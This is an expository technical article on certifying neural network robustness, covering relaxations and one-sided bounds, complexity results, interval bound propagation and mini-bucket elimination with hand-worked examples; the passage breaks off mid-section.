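# Sound but incomplete bounds for certifying neural network robustness

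## The certification question and what a one-sided answer means

Neural network certification is the part of formal verification that tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because each test checks one input and the region usually contains infinitely many. Interest in the problem dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that slight, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make an accurate network give a wrong answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Defences soon followed, but better attacks defeated many of them. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), traces the interest in certification to this contest, since a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

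Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so most methods that scale to larger networks solve an easier problem instead. If such a method succeeds, the network is safe on that input, but a failure could mean either that the network is unsafe or that the method was too crude.

### Networks, perturbations and margins

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates affine layers, which multiply their input vector by a weight matrix and add a bias vector, with ReLU layers, which apply ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry. The last layer is affine and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Finding the extreme values of these scores over a box of inputs is hard because ReLUs can switch between outputting zero and passing their input through unchanged. In any region where no ReLU switches, the whole network is a single affine function, and its extreme values over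 a box are easy to find.

Let x0 be an input that the network classifies correctly. The perturbation set X holds the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x0, usually all points within distance ε of x0. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate may change by up to ε, so X is a box. Under the ℓ1 norm, the absolute changes across all coordinates may sum to at most ε. X can also describe a physical situation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, among other things, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course.

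For each rival class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. Li and colleagues state certification as a minimisation problem, in which the network is robust at x0 if the smallest margin over X is positive for every rival. The same problem can be posed as a query for a counterexample, a point in X where some margin is zero or negative. Verification tools use the terms of logic solvers and report SAT (satisfiable) if such a point exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if the query is infeasible, so UNSAT means that the network is robust at x0. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this convention as part of VNN-LIB, the common specification language used in the annual verification competition.

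### What a relaxation proves

A verifier is sound if it outputs "robust" only when the network is robust. It is complete if it outputs "robust" whenever the network is robust. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "robust" is complete. Li and colleagues borrow terms from medical testing to say that a sound verifier produces no false positives and a complete one produces no false negatives.

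A relaxation replaces the counterexample query with an easier query whose solutions include all solutions of the original. Write C for the set of true counterexamples and R for the set of solutions to the relaxed query, so that C is a subset of R. Then:

- If R is empty, C is empty too, and the network is robust.
- If R contains a point, that point may lie outside C, so C may or may not be empty.

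This is enough for soundness, however loosely R fits C. With a poor fit the user can prove fewer properties, but the proofs are still correct. When the relaxed query has a solution, the user can run the network on the input it contains. If that input is a real counterexample, the question is settled; otherwise it remains open.

A one-sided bound is a relaxation in this sense. Suppose a method proves that a network's output never exceeds some number U, and the property fails if the output exceeds a threshold c. The relaxed query treats every number up to U as a possible output and checks whether any of them exceeds c. If U is at most c, none does, so no actual output does either.

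### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

s(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

The question is whether s can exceed a threshold c. To connect this with classification, let s be the score of a rival class and c the constant score of the correct one; the margin is then c − s(x). (When s equals c exactly, the scores tie. None of the thresholds below produces a tie.)

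The true maximum of s is 2. For any numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, because each ReLU either drops its term or keeps it, whichever gives more. Here a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, so

s(x) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

None of the four expressions can exceed 2 on the box. The network reaches this limit along the whole edge x1 = 1, where s = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2. At x = (1, 0), for example, the output is 1 + 1 = 2.

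Now imagine a verifier that does not know this and has only established, correctly, that s never exceeds 3.

| Threshold c | Can s exceed c? | Conclusion from the bound of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | No | Safe |
| 2.5 | No | Unknown |
| 1.5 | Yes, for instance at x = (1, 0) | Unknown |

For c = 3.5, the loose bound certifies the network just as the exact maximum would. The verifier returns "unknown" for both c = 2.5, where the network is safe, and c = 1.5, where it is unsafe. "Unknown" should therefore not be read as a mild form of "unsafe", and a bound that exceeds the threshold by only a little should not be taken as reassurance. The excess is the sum of the exact maximum minus c and the verifier's slack, which is 1 here, and the user sees only that sum.

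Tightening the verifier's upper bound from 3 to 2.4 would prove safety for c = 2.5. No amount of tightening can settle c = 1.5, because every correct upper bound is at least 2, so that case requires a counterexample.

### Why the exact answer is expensive

Suppose someone claims that the threshold 1.5 is unsafe and offers the point (1, 0). Anyone can check the claim by running the network once on that point. The claim that 2.5 is safe, however, covers every point in the box. In the example, four expressions cover all the cases because two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off. With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n combinations, and as Katz and colleagues note, a naive encoding can force a solver to work through all of them.

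A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in the class, which would show that P = NP, a result few theorists expect. Katz and colleagues argued that the counterexample query for ReLU networks, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, is NP-complete.

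Their argument for hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is then the affine step 1 − x. A clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A final neuron adds up the clauses. Whether the sum can reach the number of clauses is the original puzzle over again, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

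Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a flaw in each half of this proof and repaired both. The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the construction needs extra neurons that keep each input near 0 or 1. The neurons that Katz and colleagues proposed do not do this: with a small tolerance ε, the input 2ε passes the test. Sälzer and Lange use

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

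instead, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The other flaw concerned the easy-looking direction. A forward pass is a quick check only if the counterexample itself is short enough to write down, and the original proof put no limit on its length. The repair is to guess the on-or-off state of every ReLU rather than the input. Once those states are fixed, what remains is a linear program, and a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial length. So the theorem stands. It even holds for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, the shape of the running example, although the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

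Strictly, it is the counterexample query that is NP-complete, though writers in the field often say that "robustness verification is NP-complete". Robustness is the answer "no" to that query, so it belongs to coNP, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete even for networks four neurons wide. If every robust network had a short proof of its robustness, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Many robust networks do have short proofs, such as an infeasible relaxation. For example, the bound of 3 rules out a counterexample at c = 3.5 in one line. But no known kind of proof stays short for all robust networks.

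*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the asymmetry with a network built from a graph. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each vertex, and two neurons, ReLU(xi − xj) and ReLU(xj − xi), for each edge between vertices i and j. The two neurons add up to |xi − xj|, and the network outputs the sum over all edges. This output is convex in each input, so any input can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the output, and the maximum is reached at a point where every input is 0 or 1. Such a point splits the vertices into two groups, and the output is the number of edges between them. The largest output is therefore the size of the graph's largest cut. For a triangle it is 2, because no split puts all three edges between the groups. Presenting a split is enough to show that a graph has a cut of at least k edges, but no one knows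 a short way to prove, for every graph without such a cut, that none exists.

### What the hardness results leave open

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on all ReLU networks. This is a worst-case result. In the paper that contains this theorem, Katz and colleagues also proved exact properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each. They could do this because their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

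Certification is also easier when the network has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that lists every region on which the network is affine and solves a linear program on each. For a network with ℓ layers, width n and d inputs, this takes n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, up to a polynomial factor, so the running time is polynomial when d and ℓ are fixed. The paper also proves that no method can be essentially faster, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Because the exponent grows with d, the method is of little use for images with hundreds of pixels.

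Soltanalian tests whether the hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights by adding random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The construction starts from 3-SAT formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. The distance between the safe and unsafe cases then grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, and noise of that size changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every such noisy network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. This result comes from a single-author technical report from July 2026. It applies to networks that an adversary chooses before the noise is added, so it does not show whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

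*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for one version of the problem, even a close approximation to the exact answer is hard to guarantee in general. Let r0 be the size of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes the network's decision, and let r ≤ r0 be the radius that a verifier certifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that r0/r is at most (1 − o(1))·ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

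The proof starts from the set-cover problem: given a family of sets, cover all the elements with as few sets as possible. Each set becomes an input, and all inputs start at 0. The output turns positive only when every element belongs to some set whose input has risen close to 1. The ℓ1 size of the smallest counterexample then counts, almost exactly, the sets in the smallest cover, and earlier work had shown that this number is hard to approximate within the same logarithmic factor. (The construction contains nodes that take a maximum or a minimum, which cost additional ReLUs, so the constant before the logarithm depends on what one counts as a neuron.)

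The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm, though Li and colleagues cite it without that restriction. It also concerns a guarantee over all networks, so it implies little about how tight a bound is on the networks found in practice. In the same paper, Weng and colleagues introduce fast bounds. On small networks where the exact answer was available, these bounds came within a factor of two to three of it, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver.

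An even stronger hardness result applies to bounds on the output itself, such as the 3 in the running example. According to Froese and colleagues, approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Deciding whether a network can produce a positive output at all is already hard, and an approximation with a guaranteed factor would decide it, because any fixed multiple of zero is zero. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that when a narrow network runs repeatedly on its own output, estimating the worst case to within a fixed additive error below 1/4 is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast and sound bound is therefore very loose on some network, and a user can't tell from the bound alone when this happens.

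### Attack search errs the other way

An attack searches for a counterexample directly, usually by starting somewhere in X and moving step by step in the direction that lowers the margin. If it finds one, a forward pass confirms it, which proves that the network is not robust at x0. If it finds none, a counterexample may still exist somewhere the search didn't look. An attack can therefore establish "unsafe" but never "safe", and a sound relaxation can do only the reverse.

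In the running example, an attack that reaches (1, 0) finds an output of 2, which shows that the threshold 1.5 is unsafe. An attack that gets stuck at (0.6, 0) finds an output of only 1.2, so it returns no counterexample. Every output an attack finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the verifier's 3 is an upper bound. The maximum therefore lies between 2 and 3. Thresholds below 2 are unsafe, thresholds of 3 or more are safe, and 2.5 is undecided. Li and colleagues observe that an attack that always finds a counterexample when one exists would be a complete verifier.

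The same bracket applies to a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a stated verifier proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that it classifies correctly and on which a stated attack finds no counterexample. Between them lies the true robust accuracy, the share on which the network is correct and really robust. Every input with a sound proof is robust, provided that the verifier's arithmetic is exact, and every robust input withstands every attack. Hence

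certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack finds counterexamples for 150 of these, and a verifier proves 600 of the remaining 750 robust. The true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is then between 60 and 75 per cent, because the other 150 correctly classified images have neither a counterexample nor a proof. A better attack can lower the upper figure and a better verifier can raise the lower one, without any change to the network.

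For this reason, neither figure depends on the network alone. A network can have low certified accuracy because it is fragile, or because it is robust but the verifier cannot prove it. Li and colleagues report that the second case is common among networks trained to resist attacks but not to be verified. They report that complete verification can certify high robustness for such networks when they are small enough, while most incomplete verifiers cannot.

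## Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of any useful verifier. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. IBP applies interval arithmetic, the subject of a 1966 book by Ramon Moore, to neural networks, and it needs only two rules for a ReLU network.

### Two rules and a proof

Suppose the values entering an affine layer lie in known intervals, the j-th between lj and uj. Let μ be the vector of midpoints and r the vector of radii, so that μj = (lj + uj)/2 and rj = (uj − lj)/2. If the layer computes Wz + b, the intervals of its outputs have

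midpoints Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A negative weight flips an interval over without making it any narrower, so only the size of a weight matters for the radius. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the second rule applies it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) states the rules in this form. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent affine rule that works directly with the endpoints of the intervals. Each lower bound combines the lower endpoints of inputs with positive weights and the upper endpoints of inputs with negative weights.

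Soundness follows by induction over the layers. The claim is that for every input in the perturbation set X, the value of every neuron lies in its interval. This holds at the input layer, where the intervals form a box that contains X. (For an ℓ∞ perturbation the box is X itself; for an ℓ1 perturbation it is larger.) Now assume the claim for one layer, and let z be the values that some input in X produces there. Each zj differs from μj by at most rj. After an affine layer, output i therefore differs from its new midpoint by

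|Σj Wij (zj − μj)| ≤ Σj |Wij| rj,

and the right-hand side is the new radius. After a ReLU layer the claim holds because l ≤ z ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u). So it passes from layer to layer up to the output. The proof assumes exact arithmetic; a computer has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up to keep it valid.

A forward pass needs one matrix multiplication per affine layer, and the midpoint rule needs two, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Working directly with the interval endpoints takes four matrix multiplications per layer.

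### The running example

In the network s(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1. Each sum in the first layer then has midpoint 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies in [−2, 2], and each ReLU output lies in [0, 2]. Adding the two outputs gives [0, 4]. The true maximum is 2, so the slack is 2. IBP can't certify any of the thresholds 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, although the first two are safe.

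Every interval before the final addition is exact. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1). No input makes both equal to 2, since that would require x1 = 2. IBP can't use this fact because it keeps only a range for each neuron, not which values occur together. The possible pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). IBP replaces the diamond with the square around it, which has twice the area, and the bound of 4 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2), outside the diamond.

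The simplest example of this loss of precision is x − x, which is always 0. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives this example for x between 0 and 1, where interval subtraction produces [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as separate variables with the same range. Mini-bucket elimination turns this idea into a general method.

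IBP also loses precision where no ReLU switches on or off. In the box of radius 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0), both sums stay between 0.3 and 0.7, so both ReLUs are on and the network computes 2·x1, with outputs from 0.8 to 1.2. IBP returns the wider interval [0.6, 1.4] because x2, which cancels out of the true function, widens the intervals for both sums, and adding those intervals keeps the extra width.

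Computing a classifier's margins from separate score intervals introduces the same error at the last layer. Suppose one hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2] and the two scores are h + 1 and h. The margin is always 1, but the score intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], and subtracting them gives a worst-case margin of 1 − 2 = −1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction before applying the interval rule. In the example, h cancels and the computed margin is exactly 1. This works only for the last layer, because a ReLU follows every earlier one.

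If a network has no negative weights, every neuron takes its highest value at the upper corner of the input box and its lowest at the lower corner, so IBP is exact.

### How the error grows with depth

For a stack of linear layers W1, …, WL, one can write down both the true radii and the computed ones:

true: |WL ⋯ W1| r, IBP: |WL| ⋯ |W1| r.

To compute the true radii, one multiplies the matrices and then takes absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

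The gap between the IBP bounds and the true output range can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and every layer maps (x1, x2) to ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2). This map is a reflection, so applying it twice returns the original point, and after 20 layers the output equals the input. But IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer, so after 20 layers its interval for each coordinate is [−1024, 1024]. A ReLU network can reproduce this example if its biases are large enough to keep every neuron active. The bounds need not grow this fast in real networks, where ReLUs can also remove error, since any interval wholly below zero becomes the single value 0.

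*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) also compares layer-by-layer boxes with the best possible output box. Its theory is for deep linear networks but also applies locally to ReLU networks, because the same neurons stay on under small enough perturbations. The paper derives the exact conditions under which the two boxes coincide and calls their degree of agreement "propagation tightness". Training a network with IBP increases its tightness, which helps explain why a bound that Gowal and colleagues call "quite weak for general networks" became useful in training.

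### For any function, some network suits intervals

IBP bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP returns the exact range [0, 1] for the first network and [−1, 2] for the second. Baader and colleagues use a similar pair to motivate their main theorem that there is always a network for which IBP's bounds are exact up to a small error.

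Let f be a continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, and fix a tolerance δ > 0. By the theorem, there is a single ReLU network n for which IBP approximates the range of f on every box B in the set. If f ranges from l to u on B, the interval that IBP computes for n lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ]. This interval contains every output of n on B, but it may miss some values of f because n only approximates f. In the paper's example, f(x) = 3x − x³ ranges from −2 to 2 on [−1, 1], and with δ = 1.6 the interval for the network is [−2, 1.2].

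The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds one subnetwork per slice. Each subnetwork outputs 1 where f is well above its slice and 0 where f is well below it. It is a sum of small bumps on a grid of inputs, capped at 1. For a given box, IBP is exact for slices clearly above or below the range of f over that box. It is also exact for slices inside that range, because their subnetworks can take any value from 0 to 1 on the box. At most four slices, two at each end of the range, can therefore contribute error, and each contributes no more than its height.

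The capping step alone would make IBP exact on the running example. Since s never exceeds 2 on the box, 2 − ReLU(2 − s(x)) equals s(x) there. IBP takes s in [0, 4] to 2 − s in [−2, 2], then to [0, 2] after the ReLU, and ends with [0, 2]. But building this network requires already knowing that the maximum of s is 2, which is what the verifier was supposed to find.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem beyond ReLU and shows that this difficulty is general. The extended theorem covers any activation function that can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off on both sides. Sigmoid, tanh and most other activation functions in use meet this condition. The theorem also implies a result about classifiers. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust at radius ε around each of a finite set of points, and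 its output never touches the decision boundary within the perturbation boxes around them. Then some network agrees with the classifier on those points, and IBP proves that network robust at radius ε around each of them. The proof chooses δ smaller than the minimum distance between the classifier's output and the decision boundary over those boxes.

Finding such a network is another matter. The known constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs, since a grid with only two cells per pixel already has 2^784 cells for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient construction exists unless P = NP. If there were one, a user could convert any network and read off its approximate range with a single run of IBP. For networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, however, estimating the range to within any fixed δ below 1/2 is NP-hard. (At δ = 1/2 the problem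 becomes trivial, because "exactly 1/2" is always close enough.)

### Three points that no network can fully certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, seem to prove the opposite. They place three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, and label them negative, positive and negative. The perturbation intervals around these points are disjoint when the radius is below 1. A small ReLU network can compute the function 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it classifies all three points robustly at every such radius. But there is no single ReLU network, of any depth or width, for which IBP certifies all three points at every radius below 1.

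The proof uses a theorem about networks that give the same output v at two different inputs p and q. If the network has one input, IBP includes v among the possible outputs for some interval strictly inside (p, q). For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, which equals 0 only at −1 and 1. On [−1/2, 1/2], each ReLU lies in [0, 1/2], so IBP returns [0, 1].

Any network that is robust at the three points for every radius below 1 has positive output between −1 and 1 and negative output just beyond, so by continuity its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, there is an input interval strictly between −1 and 1 for which IBP's output interval includes 0. At a radius slightly below 1, the perturbation interval around the middle point contains this input interval. Enlarging the input interval never shrinks IBP's output interval, so IBP fails to certify the middle point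 at that radius.

The same theorem also limits when IBP can be exact. A function of one variable that rises and then falls takes some value twice, so no ReLU network can compute it with IBP exact on every interval. The argument does not apply to functions that only rise or only fall, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that every such function made of finitely many straight pieces has a ReLU network on which IBP is exact. The network is a sum of ramps that all rise together, so every term reaches its maximum at the same end of the interval. The result fails with two inputs, even for max(x, y), which never decreases in either input and whose range on a box follows from its values at two corners.

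### Why the results are compatible

The universal theorem gives a network for each fixed tolerance, so a smaller tolerance may require a different network. Mirman and colleagues require a single network to work for every radius up to the point where the perturbation intervals touch. As the radius approaches 1, the output must come arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, so no fixed δ > 0 is small enough for every radius.

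A family of networks for the three points makes the difference visible. For a number t between 0 and 1, let

g(x) = 1 − a·ReLU(x − t) − a·ReLU(−x − t), with a = 1/(1 − t).

The graph of g is flat at 1 between −t and t, then falls with slope a on each side, crossing zero at −1 and 1. Every member of the family is therefore robust at all radii below 1. Around the outer points, only one of the two ReLUs is active, and IBP gets the sign right. Around 0, at a radius ε above t, its lower bound is 1 − 2a(ε − t), which is positive as long as ε is below (1 + t)/2.

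| t | Slope a | IBP certifies all three points at radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 |

For any radius below 1, some network in the family is provably robust at that radius, but no single network is provably robust at every such radius. Radii closer to 1 require steeper networks.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining why certified accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy. At the time, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, was about 60 per cent, while the best ordinary accuracy was over 95 per cent. The three-point theorem does not support a claim that strong, because a benchmark fixes one radius, and the universal theorem guarantees a network that IBP can certify on all the images as long as the perturbation boxes of differently labelled images stay apart.

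Their other main theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with a single hidden layer. The points are 2 apart with alternating labels of +1 and −1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify any such network on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.9, certification is therefore impossible on eight or more points. Networks with one hidden layer can still be robust on these points at every radius below 1, so the obstacle is the interval analysis. This limit does not apply to deeper networks. For them, the 2019 paper by Baader and colleagues implies that if training produces no certifiable network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser did not find the right weights.

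## Mini-bucket elimination

Interval arithmetic drops every link between two neurons that share an input. Mini-bucket elimination keeps some of these links, and a single number, i, controls how many. The method comes from probabilistic reasoning. *Mini-Buckets* (Dechter and Rish, 2003) applies it to tasks such as finding the most likely combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. These tasks involve maximising a product of many probability tables, each involving only a few variables. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the general problem is to maximise a sum of functions, each of a few variables that take finitely many values.

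### Exact elimination

Rahman, Rouhani and Gogate (2021), in *Novel Upper Bounds for the Constrained Most Probable Explanation Task*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. The variables X1, X2 and X3 each take the value 0 or 1, and three functions each assign a score to a pair of them.

| Values of the pair | f1(X1, X2) | f2(X2, X3) | f3(X1, X3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
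| 0, 1 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 1, 0 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 1, 1 | 12 | 12 | 11 |

The largest total is 15 + 7 + 19 = 41, at (X1, X2, X3) = (0, 0, 1). We can check this by trying all eight assignments, but n variables have 2^n assignments. Bucket elimination avoids listing them all by removing one variable at a time.

To remove X1, put every function that mentions it into a "bucket". Here the bucket holds f1 and f3. Add them, and for each pair of values of X2 and X3 keep the better choice of X1:

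h(X2, X3) = max over X1 of [f1(X1, X2) + f3(X1, X3)].

This gives h(0,0) = 30, h(0,1) = 34, h(1,0) = 32 and h(1,1) = 23. The maximum of f2 + h over the remaining variables, X2 and X3, is still 41, from 7 + 34. Removing these variables in the same way leaves the constant 41.

The time and memory that bucket elimination needs depend on how large the new tables get. The variables form a graph, with an edge between any two that share a function. Removing a variable creates a function of all its remaining neighbours, so it joins them all to each other. The induced width w of an elimination order is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any variable has when it is removed. With n variables of at most d values each, bucket elimination takes time and memory of order n·d^(w+1).

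The order in which variables are eliminated can greatly affect the size of the tables. In a five-variable example of Dechter and Rish, removing one variable first creates a table over the four others, while a different order never creates a table over more than two. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and for some problems every known order creates tables too large to be practical. Rahman and colleagues use a benchmark grid of 1,600 two-valued variables for which a standard ordering rule gives a width of 113. Exact elimination in that order would need a table with about 2 × 10^34 entries.

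### Splitting a bucket

When a bucket is too large, the mini-bucket step divides its functions into smaller groups and maximises each group separately. The result is an upper bound because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima:

max over x of [f(x) + g(x)] ≤ max over x of f(x) + max over x of g(x).

The left side has to use the same x in both terms, and the right side doesn't.

In the example, splitting the bucket of X1 replaces h with two functions of one variable each. Maximising f1 over X1 gives 15 for X2 = 0 and 12 for X2 = 1. Maximising f3 over X1 gives 20 for X3 = 0 and 19 for X3 = 1. The sum of these two functions and f2 is 41, 41, 34 and 43 for the four pairs (X2, X3), so the bound is 43.

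This bound rules out a score of 44, but it allows both 42, which is also impossible, and 41, which is attainable.

The same computation also suggests a solution. The upper bound of 43 comes from X2 = X3 = 1, and the best X1 for those values is 1, which gives a total of 35. The true maximum therefore lies between 35 and 43. In robustness certification, an adversarial attack provides this kind of lower bound. Here the lower bound is loose, 6 below the true maximum of 41.

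The parameter i is the largest number of variables that a mini-bucket may contain. The bucket of X1 stays whole with i = 3, so the answer is exact, but it splits with i = 2. Dechter and Rish proved that the algorithm takes time and memory of order r·d^i for r input functions, whatever the induced width w, and that it coincides with exact elimination once i exceeds w. Their partition rule keeps mini-buckets as large as i allows. It also groups a function with another that involves all of its variables, since this does not enlarge the table. A partition is guaranteed to exist only if i is at least the number of variables in the largest single function, because splitting a bucket does not divide the functions in it.

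Dechter and Rish measured how loose the bound was on 200 random networks with 60 two-valued variables and 90 edges, where exact elimination was feasible. With i = 5, the upper bound on the maximum probability averaged 6.1 times the true value, and the algorithm ran about 113 times faster than exact elimination. With i = 11, the bound averaged 1.6 times the true value, and the algorithm was 24 times faster. On denser networks, with 100 variables and 200 edges, a run with i = 20 took 550 seconds, and the upper bound was still about 100 times the probability of the best solution found.

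### The same bound from copied variables

The bound of 43 uses X1 = 1 in f1, for a score of 12, and X1 = 0 in f3, for a score of 19. Replacing X1 in f3 with a copy, X1′, and solving the resulting four-variable problem exactly gives the same bound. This problem is a relaxation of the original because every assignment to the original variables corresponds to one in which X1′ = X1.

Choi, Chavira and Darwiche (*Node Splitting*, 2012) prove that this holds in general for Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models drawn as directed graphs. Each run of mini-bucket elimination gives the same bound as exact elimination on a network in which some nodes have been split into copies, and takes the same amount of computation. In their smallest example, a variable A causes a variable B. A takes its second value with probability 0.8. B takes its second value with probability 0.9 if A has its first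 value, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. In the most likely combination, A takes its second value and B its first, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If B instead reads a copy of A, the original can take its second value while the copy takes its first, which gives an upper bound of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Any exact algorithm can solve the copied problem, so a user isn't tied to elimination. Choi and colleagues also prove that splitting further can never tighten the bound. If every use of every variable gets its own copy, each variable appears only once in the formula. Interval arithmetic is exact on such formulas, so interval bounds on a neural network are the result of splitting every variable this way.

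### Shifting costs between copies

The copies of X1 disagree because a different value is best for each function. A cost shift changes which values are best by adding some amount c(X1) to f1 and subtracting the same amount from f3. This leaves every total unchanged as long as the copies agree.

Moving one unit at X1 = 0 from f3 to f1 raises the two entries of f1 with X1 = 0 to 16 and 4, and lowers those of f3 to 13 and 18. Repeating the mini-bucket computation gives 42 for (X2, X3) = (0, 0), 41 for (0, 1), 34 for (1, 0) and 42 for (1, 1). The bound drops from 43 to 42, and the tables are no larger than before.

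No shift between the copies can lower it further. Consider two assignments in which they disagree:

- X1 = 0, X2 = X3 = 0 and X1′ = 1, with an original total of 15 + 6 + 20 = 41;
- X1 = 1, X2 = X3 = 1 and X1′ = 0, with an original total of 12 + 12 + 19 = 43.

Any shift adds to one total what it takes from the other, so the two always sum to 84 and one of them is at least 42. Reaching 41 requires a larger mini-bucket.

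Ihler, Flerova and colleagues (2012), in *Join-graph based cost-shifting schemes*, treat the search for the best shifts as the dual of a linear programming relaxation. The dual is a companion minimisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid upper bound, so a solver can stop at any time and keep the bound it has. Their simple update, which they call max-marginal matching, computes the best score that each of two functions can reach for each value of the shared variable, then shifts half the difference from the higher to the lower so that the two become equal.

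On the three-variable example, one such update at X1 loosens the mini-bucket bound. With X1 = 0, the best scores of f1 and f3 are 15 and 19, so both become 17. With X1 = 1, they are 12 and 20, so both become 16. This lowers the crudest bound, the sum of the separate maxima of all three functions, from 47 to 46. But the update does not account for f2, which is outside the bucket, and the mini-bucket bound rises from 43 to 45, though it is still valid. Ihler and colleagues also give an iterative version, which repeats the updates across all the mini-buckets and so takes the other functions into account.

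### The running example

The network s(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is convex, so it reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. To find the maximum, one can therefore treat x1 and x2 as variables with only two values, −1 and 1.

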